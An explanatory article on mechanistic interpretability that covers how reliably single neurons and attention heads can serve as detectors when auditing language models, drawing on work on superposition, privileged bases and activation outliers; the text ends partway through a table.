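# When single neurons and attention heads can be trusted in auditing neural networks

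## What an audit asks of a single neuron or attention head

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples, and nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows. Developers can test the network, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations.

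Researchers have long found parts of neural networks that seem to do one recognisable job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how people inspecting language networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. If a part like this becomes active exactly when a model is about to do something its developers forbid, an auditor can use it as a simple safety tool, watching it and raising an alarm when it activates. Whether the alarm can be trusted depends on several separate things the auditor has to establish about the part.

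### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of picturing the calculation that is now common in the field:

```
token
  → embedding (a list of numbers for that token)
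  → residual stream
       + what the attention heads add
       + what the MLP layer adds
       (the same pair of steps, many times over)
  → unembedding
  → a score for every possible next token
```

The residual stream is a running sum at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, and every later component computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Heads in the same layer work independently.

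The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and it contains the neurons. In the standard design, the activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at that position, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights fixed by training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The layer then adds $a_i$ times a fixed vector to the stream. So a neuron gives one number per token, and that number says how strongly the neuron's own contribution enters the sum. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron has a better chance of carrying a meaning of its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream has.

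In 2020, the online journal Distill opened a series of articles on neurons in image models. The organisers proposed going through a vision model called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. It has about 10,000 neurons, a number they thought a group could manage.

Attention heads are harder to audit than neurons because a head produces a pattern of weights and a vector rather than a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) leaves heads out of its framework for this reason. To set an alarm on a head, an auditor must first choose which number to read from it, such as the weight it places on a particular earlier token.

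### Features and the tools for finding them

An auditor hopes that a unit stands for a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The commonly suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

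Because some neurons are polysemantic, researchers built other detectors to use alongside single neurons. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of many activations, with the weights fitted on labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called an SAE latent, and researchers hope that latents are closer to monosemantic than neurons are.

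Neither tool shows whether the model uses what the tool finds. To test that, researchers use ablation. They replace a unit's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then run the rest of the calculation and see what changes in the output.

### Why single units attract auditors

Neurons appeal to auditors mainly because they take little extra work to measure. A model computes their activations whenever it runs, so an auditor only has to record them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. Each neuron also has a separate activation for each token, so an auditor can see which word in a passage activated it.

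Using a probe instead of a single neuron or head requires labelled examples, and using an SAE requires a separate training run. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples of activations to decompose a single layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. An SAE also reproduces the model's activations only approximately, so it misses some of what the model does.

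Recent evidence suggests that plain neurons are more useful to auditors than their reputation implies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones running normally and froze the others at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, which makes this account roughly as compact as one that uses SAE latents. The result is somewhat encouraging for auditors, though it doesn't show that a single neuron could do the job alone.

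And only the reading is free. Knowing what the reading means takes work, and the work divides into five questions.

### Five questions about a unit

1. Selectivity: does the unit respond to one thing only?
2. Coverage: does it respond whenever that thing is present?
3. Causal role: does the model use it?
4. Isolation: does anything else in the model do the same job?
5. Durability: do the answers hold on new inputs and after further training?

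A unit can do perfectly on one of these and badly on another. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 passages, of which 1,000 are French, and finds a neuron that is active on 500 of the French passages and no others. Its selectivity on this sample is perfect, but its coverage is poor because it misses half of the French passages.

Standard measures describe the neuron as a detector. Recall is the share of real cases it flags, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here none of the 9,000. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, here 100%. Precision depends on both the detector and how common the target is, which becomes important when the target is rare.

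The fourth measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a random French passage is compared with a random non-French one, the neuron scores the French passage higher half the time. Otherwise it is inactive on both, which is a tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

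The auditor probably found this neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which is a common way to interpret a unit. Every one of those inputs would be French, so the auditor would label the neuron a "French detector" without seeing the 500 French passages that don't activate it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) suggests that high precision with low recall, as in this case, can mean that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns.

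Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron is active only on the three pets, which are the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all of its activations, but the neuron is inactive on half of the animals. If the label is "dog", the neuron is active on every dog, but a third of its activations are on the cat. Only "pet" avoids both errors, so an evaluation has to measure both.

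They then tested 18 measures by deliberately corrupting the labels and checking whether the score dropped. Most of the measures failed, including AUROC. In the French sample, suppose a better neuron is equally active on all 1,000 French passages, and the label "French" is removed from half of them. Precision falls from 100% to 50%, but AUROC falls only from 1 to about 0.97, because the mislabelled passages are just 500 of the 9,500 negatives. A neuron can therefore have an excellent AUROC for a description that is much too narrow.

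The coverage problem remains when an audit uses SAE latents instead of neurons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model writes new texts that closely resemble those that activate a given latent. Many latents with a clear interpretation often failed to activate on the new texts, and the average activation rate on these texts fell as the dictionaries got larger.

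### What "this neuron detects X" can assert

Writers who say "this neuron detects X" may mean any of the five things, and they do not always specify which. Barez and colleagues give a fairly demanding definition. They say a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing the activation can shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. This definition requires coverage, selectivity and a causal role, but not isolation or durability.

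How far apart the claims can come is clear from an audit by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of some 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to score how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons from among the best-scoring 0.6%. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted. In the terms above that is a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. (Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, attach the two names the other way round, because they grade the description as a prediction about the neuron.)

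The high scores came from a small and lopsided sample of five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

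Huang and colleagues tested causal role by swapping activations. They gave the model a prompt of the form "The year after Y is", which it completes correctly, and replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value on a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied. This is a hard test to pass, and a neuron can fail it for two reasons. The neuron may have no effect on the answer, or the answer may depend on it along with a dozen others that still hold the original year, in which case the neuron has a causal role but isn't isolated.

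A real French neuron raises the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a model with 70 million parameters (weights), and setting it to zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% while hardly affecting other text. That is decent evidence of a causal role. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, zeroing a neuron of this kind raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, and an auditor cannot tell from the small increase alone whether others compensated for the missing one or whether it never mattered much. The first neuron was also not strictly selective, since it responded to French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues believe such neurons are monosemantic but call this extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron may also respond to something so rare that no ordinary sample contains it.

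Durability is the easiest of the five to forget. Another neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined looked like a nearly perfect detector of scientific paper titles, scoring above 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When they counted the same neuron's activations in raw text instead, paper titles accounted for fewer than half of them. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random words that they had barely affected the score.

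Further training can change a neuron. Barez and colleagues warn that once developers update a model, an earlier evaluation describes a version no longer in use, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change even when the measured behaviour does not. An auditor therefore has to check a neuron again after an update, even if the model behaves the same as before.

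## Which coordinates of a network can carry a meaning of their own

An auditor has to choose which numbers to record before asking any of the five questions about them. For every token, a transformer computes several lists of numbers: the residual stream, the activations inside each MLP layer, that layer's output, and the vectors inside each attention head. Each entry in a list is a coordinate. Some coordinates are much more likely than others to carry a meaning of their own, and an auditor can predict much of this difference from the architecture, without looking at any activations.

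### Why a rotation can make coordinates arbitrary

Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ and the result by a second matrix $W_2$, with nothing in between. The middle result, $W_1 x$, is a list of numbers, and an auditor might try to interpret the third one. Now take any rotation $R$, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose $R^\top$ undoes the turn, so

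$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 R^\top)(R W_1)$$

A network with the weights $R W_1$ and $W_2 R^\top$ therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, but its middle list is different, and the third number is now a mixture of all the old ones. If the third number meant "French" in the original network, it means something else in the rotated one, and no test of behaviour can distinguish the two networks. So we have no reason to expect the third coordinate to mean anything in particular. The information about French may still be present along a direction that combines many coordinates, but finding it requires a tool such as a linear probe.

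The argument fails if the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. For example, the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so it maps the vector $h = (1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If the network first rotates $h$ by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it gets $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Rotating $h$ by 45 degrees clockwise instead gives $(0, -\sqrt{2})$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, and rotating back changes nothing. The three results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes.

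Researchers call a set of axes like this a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues define it as one where the architecture applies operations that a rotation would change, which encourages features to line up with the axes. If a feature has an axis to itself, ReLU can cut off its small or negative values without disturbing other features. This can lead training to put features on axes, but doesn't guarantee it.

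Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour. A neuron's number is therefore arbitrary, and an auditor shouldn't expect neuron 900 to do the same job in a second training run.

### Where a transformer has natural axes

The MLP activations have a privileged basis, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. That includes the newer "gated" design used in models such as Llama, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

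$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are neuron $i$'s two sets of weights. Each neuron still has its own product, so the axes still matter. But the product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, which makes single neurons harder to interpret.

The MLP computes its output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix, so each output coordinate is a weighted sum of every neuron's activation in the layer. Unlike the neurons' activations, these sums do not each pass through a nonlinear function. The layer adds them directly to the residual stream.

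The residual stream should have no privileged basis either, because every component reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another. *ARO* (2026) describes how rotating the stream leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged, provided the same rotation $R$ goes into every matrix that touches the stream, from the embedding to the unembedding. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each component reads it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change.

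A second reason to doubt single coordinates of the residual stream is that far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it, so their outputs have to overlap.

For attention, the natural unit is the whole head. Standard descriptions join the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting this matrix into one block per head turns the same calculation into a sum:

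$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so an auditor can record or remove one head's contribution without changing those of the others in its layer. Each head also computes its attention weights with its own softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1. An arbitrary blend of two heads would generally change both sets of weights.

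The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, often with 64 or 128 numbers each. Its attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and its output depends on the value and output matrices only through $W_O W_V$. A rotation $R$ inserted into either product cancels out, as in $(R W_Q)^\top (R W_K) = W_Q^\top W_K$. (Models that encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates are a partial exception.) Monitoring the 17th number of a head's value vector therefore makes little sense. Attention weights and the length of the head's output vector are better choices because these rotations don't change them.

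An attention head can be separated from the rest of the network, but it doesn't necessarily do only one job. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences. The correct calculation, which the researchers knew exactly, consisted of several independent updates. Sometimes a head specialised in one update, sometimes several heads shared an update, and sometimes a single head contributed to more than one. Even heads that looked uninterpretable individually could together perform a precise calculation.

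Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real text. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces. They chose the pieces so that only a few would be needed on any one input, even when an adversary picked which of the others to remove. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads.

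### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run large models at low numerical precision, found that some coordinates of the residual stream are up to 20 times larger than any of the others. According to the rotation argument, the coordinates should look alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why they don't in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

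If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all of them, adding roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of $d$ coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate should then have received about 3% of any feature's size. But in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions produced outliers, defined as values above 6 or below −6.

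They also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (x - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{average of } (x - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

where $x$ runs over the coordinates of one token's vector and $\mu$ is their average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like samples from a normal distribution, so a stream with arbitrary axes should score about 3. The real stream scored far higher. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, the score fell to almost exactly 3. The outliers were therefore tied to the particular axes in which the model stores its numbers. (The test works in one direction only. A score well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a score of 3 doesn't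 prove there isn't one.)

Elhage and colleagues then tested the likely causes. One was LayerNorm, a rescaling step that subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Both operations depend on the axes. They trained a model using a version of LayerNorm without either operation. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

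Rounding was another candidate explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might reduce rounding errors. But rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and the change was smaller than the difference in loss between training runs with different random starting points.

To test whether rounding mattered during training, they trained two more models with fixed rotations between the layers and the stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and every write. Both learned about as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates the layers used. In the other model, only slight tails appeared. So the outliers followed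 the axes of the weights, and many layers had to use the same axes for the outliers to build up.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, can treat the coordinate axes as special even where the architecture does not. Adam, which most developers use in some form, does this. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square for each weight, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, only the sign of each gradient component remains. For two weights with the gradient $(3, 1)$, Adam's step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. Rotate the gradient 45 degrees anticlockwise, apply the same rule and rotate back, and the step is proportional to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. SGD's step is proportional to $(3, 1)$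 either way.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but said they couldn't establish this conclusively. Singh (2026) made the case much stronger in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* by training copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their query-key products were 56% apart by the end of training.

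The direct test is to train the same model with both optimisers. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis climbed above 100 with Adam and stayed near 3 with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues ran a larger version with a 130-million-parameter model in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient into random axes, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the step back. In their results, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

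| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (a relative of Adam) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam experiment is the most informative because it changes the axes and keeps nearly everything else the same. The SGD run with momentum is also useful because it shows that a model without large outliers can predict text as well as one with them.

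Adam is only part of the explanation, though. All five of these models used a modified softmax and a rescaling step with one scale for all coordinates. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose to 323 under the ordinary softmax and was 188 under LayerNorm. This is compatible with the earlier LayerNorm experiment, which showed that outliers can arise without LayerNorm's axis-dependent steps, but not that those steps are harmless.

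### Why a large coordinate need not be a meaningful one

An auditor who scans the residual stream will notice the outliers first. The most extreme ones, called massive activations, are poor candidates for an alarm because they can't separate dangerous texts from harmless ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that they occur in the same places almost regardless of the input. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) gives their size as 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical value and lists where they occur, for instance at coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2.

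Chance also plays a large part in which coordinates become huge. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The largest three coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the three coordinates that finished largest had been the largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. The top three were the same across ten unrelated passages of text.

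Even the size of these coordinates partly reflects a training setting, weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. In experiments with a smaller model, McClendon and colleagues found that the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay, so cutting the decay to a quarter would about double the peak.

Massive activations do have a function, and they accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is useful to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. Kaul and colleagues found that in popular models the first token gets the largest weight up to 98% of the time. A high attention weight can therefore be as uninformative as a large coordinate, and often means that the head is idle.

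*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reviews findings that massive activations act like extra fixed parameters, and that outliers in the last layer add a constant bias towards frequent tokens. Removing coordinates like these can damage the model, so an auditor who relied on ablation alone might mistake them for important detectors, even though they have almost no selectivity.

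This evidence is about the few largest coordinates. Some of the milder outliers may well vary with the text, but an auditor would have to test that directly, because a coordinate's size depends on the choice of axes. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a vector with one huge entry among many ordinary ones. A suitable rotation spreads the huge entry evenly across the coordinates, so that none stands out, but the vector still contains the same information.

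### From a good basis to a small group of neurons

If MLP activations have natural axes and MLP outputs don't, explaining a behaviour should take fewer activation coordinates than output coordinates. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence patterns that range from "The parents" (are/is) to "The athletes that the managers like" (do/does). For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the coordinates and 40 new pairs to evaluate the result. The two sentences in each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural.

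The selected coordinates form a circuit, meaning a part of the network that is supposed to account for the behaviour. Let $m$ be the score the model gives the right verb minus the score it gives the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Two measures describe a circuit $C$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

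Here $m(M)$ is the result for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every candidate coordinate frozen at its average. For $m(C)$, the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, and for $m(\overline{C})$, they froze the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the whole model favours the right verb by 4 points, and freezing everything reduces that lead to zero. If the circuit alone produces a lead of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model produces a lead of 0.2 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. Auditors need both numbers because another part of the network could be able to do the same job even when the circuit is perfectly faithful, and auditors who watched only the circuit would miss the cases where that other part took over.

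Arora and colleagues found that, at similar scores, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The outputs are weighted sums of the activations, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the choice of axes. They hypothesize that the nonlinear function causes the gap. They also found a gap of about the same size in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

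The results also depended on the ranking method. The first method, integrated gradients, estimates a coordinate's influence by averaging gradients as its value moves in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents did. A newer method, RelP, replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before taking the gradient. With RelP, neurons no longer needed larger circuits, and the resulting circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on completeness as well as faithfulness. Some of the poor reputation of neurons may therefore come from the methods researchers used to rank them.

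Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all, so 200 is a tiny share, but it is still a lot of neurons for one point of grammar. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the count includes a neuron again for each position in the sentence where it appears. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, for example, ranks highly at three positions in one of the sentence patterns. A privileged basis allows a feature to have its own neuron, but training can still spread the feature over many neurons or put several features on one.

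The sign of an activation can matter too. The same neuron has strongly negative activations on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and strongly positive ones, though less consistently, on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". An alarm based only on the size of the activation would not distinguish between the two.

Arora and colleagues came closest to a single-neuron account in a second task, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital, and then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling the activations changed the model's top answer for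 every group except the one for the concept of a state.

In the group for saying a capital, scaling one neuron alone between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is strong evidence that the neuron has a causal role, but it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on text unrelated to capitals. Three other neurons in the group also have descriptions that mention capitals.

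## How many neurons are dedicated to one thing

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but a layer of 3,072 neurons can give at most 3,072 features their own neuron. Far more properties of a text can help predict its next word. A network can leave the other features out or represent several features with the same neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show when each of these happens.

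### When features share dimensions

The toy model compresses a list of $n$ features into a smaller number $m$ of dimensions and then reconstructs the list:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed layer $h$, and $b$ is a list of learned biases. Training minimises

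$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. The researchers choose the features themselves, so they know exactly what the network should represent. Nobody knows this for a real language model.

In one experiment, a small model compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the model represented more than five. The less important features began to share dimensions first, often in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually even the most important ones shared. A version without the final ReLU never represented more than five features at any sparsity.

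The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why. The model can use $W = (1, 0)$, which reproduces feature 1 exactly and replaces feature 2 with its average. Or it can use $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, the second option is also exact, because ReLU turns the unwanted negative reading into zero. It makes errors only when both features are active. If each feature is active on a share $p = 1 - S$ of inputs, the average errors are

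$$\text{dropping feature 2:}\quad \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{sharing:}\quad \frac{p^2}{3}$$

For features that are always active, the loss from dropping one is 0.083 and the loss from sharing is 0.333. For features active on a tenth of inputs, the loss is 0.031 from dropping one and only 0.003 from sharing. Sharing is better when the probability $p$ that a feature is active is below $4/7$, and dropping one is better above it. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch between the two solutions just as abruptly.

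They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One difference that matters particularly to auditors is that the compressed layer has no nonlinear function of its own, so its coordinates are arbitrary by the rotation argument. The next example therefore uses a coordinate only as a stand-in for a neuron.

### Reading one coordinate when five features share two

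With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and only two dimensions, the trained model arranged the features' directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose an auditor records the first coordinate, and feature 1 points along it. A fully active feature at angle $\theta$ then adds $\cos\theta$ to the reading. (The trained model also stretches the directions slightly and uses a small negative bias, which this example ignores.)

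| Feature | Angle | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 2 and 5 (the neighbours) | 72° and 288° | 0.31 each |
| 3 and 4 (the opposed features) | 144° and 216° | −0.81 each |

An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 is correct whenever only one feature is active. But if both of feature 1's neighbours are active without it, the reading is 0.62 and the alarm goes off falsely. If feature 1 is active with one of the opposed features, the reading is 0.19 and the alarm misses it.

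These errors are rare if the features are rare. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, always at full strength, the alarm has a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 95%. If feature 1 is instead active on only one input in 1,000, while the other four stay at 5% and the directions don't change, recall is still about 90% but precision falls to about 29%, because the neighbours cause as many false alarms as before and there are far fewer real cases. Auditors will often face this problem, since they tend to look for rare behaviour.

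Reading the second coordinate as well wouldn't solve the problem. The two neighbours together produce the point (0.62, 0), which feature 1 also produces at 62% of its full strength. No detector that reads only this layer can tell the two cases apart.

The trained model may not represent a rare feature at all. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the other four moved towards it, leaving it less room. Past a certain point, the model arranged the other four as two opposite pairs and stopped representing the rarer one, so an auditor could no longer monitor the model for that feature.

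### Which features get a neuron of their own

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for both arrangements in real language models, testing more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear probe that may use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it finds the single neuron that best predicts a feature, and increasing $k$ shows how much other neurons add.

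They probed the early layers for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different separately. For each compound, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a much wider sample of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the compound. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

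Compound words are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Two of these features are never active together, so the errors in the pentagon example can't arise. The network can identify the phrase by adding up several neurons, but an auditor who watches just one will get false alarms. The weights suggest that this arrangement is most common in the first quarter of the layers, where neurons tend to combine the large input weights and strongly negative biases that a theoretical model of superposition predicts.

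The best candidates for dedicated neurons were in the middle layers and responded to the context of a whole passage, such as its language. In a billion-parameter model, one neuron was active on the word "return" only when it appeared in code written in Go. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context features matter for so many predictions that avoiding interference is worth a whole neuron. These features are also harder to pack into shared neurons, because several can be true of the same token.

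A poor result with $k = 1$ doesn't prove that a feature is in superposition. For instance, a model may have no single neuron that responds to all athletes because it has a separate neuron for each of several sports. Each of those neurons could still be good at detecting athletes in one sport, and an auditor could combine them.

### How the number changes with the size of the model

Larger models have more neurons but also represent more features, so dedicated neurons could become more or less common. With sparse probes, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as the models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some features may also split in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

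In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted "Rosetta neurons", which recur in independently trained models, without choosing any features in advance. The idea is that a neuron with one feature should have a counterpart in another model that learned the same feature, whereas a neuron that mixes many features probably mixes them differently in each model.

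To match neurons across two language models, the researchers ran both on the same text, about 10 million tokens. The models often split text into tokens differently, so they averaged each neuron's activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. They then computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most correlated partner. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a match is weaker evidence than it may sound, and even untrained networks produce a few matches.

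The clearest numbers come from pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share of neurons matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
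| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

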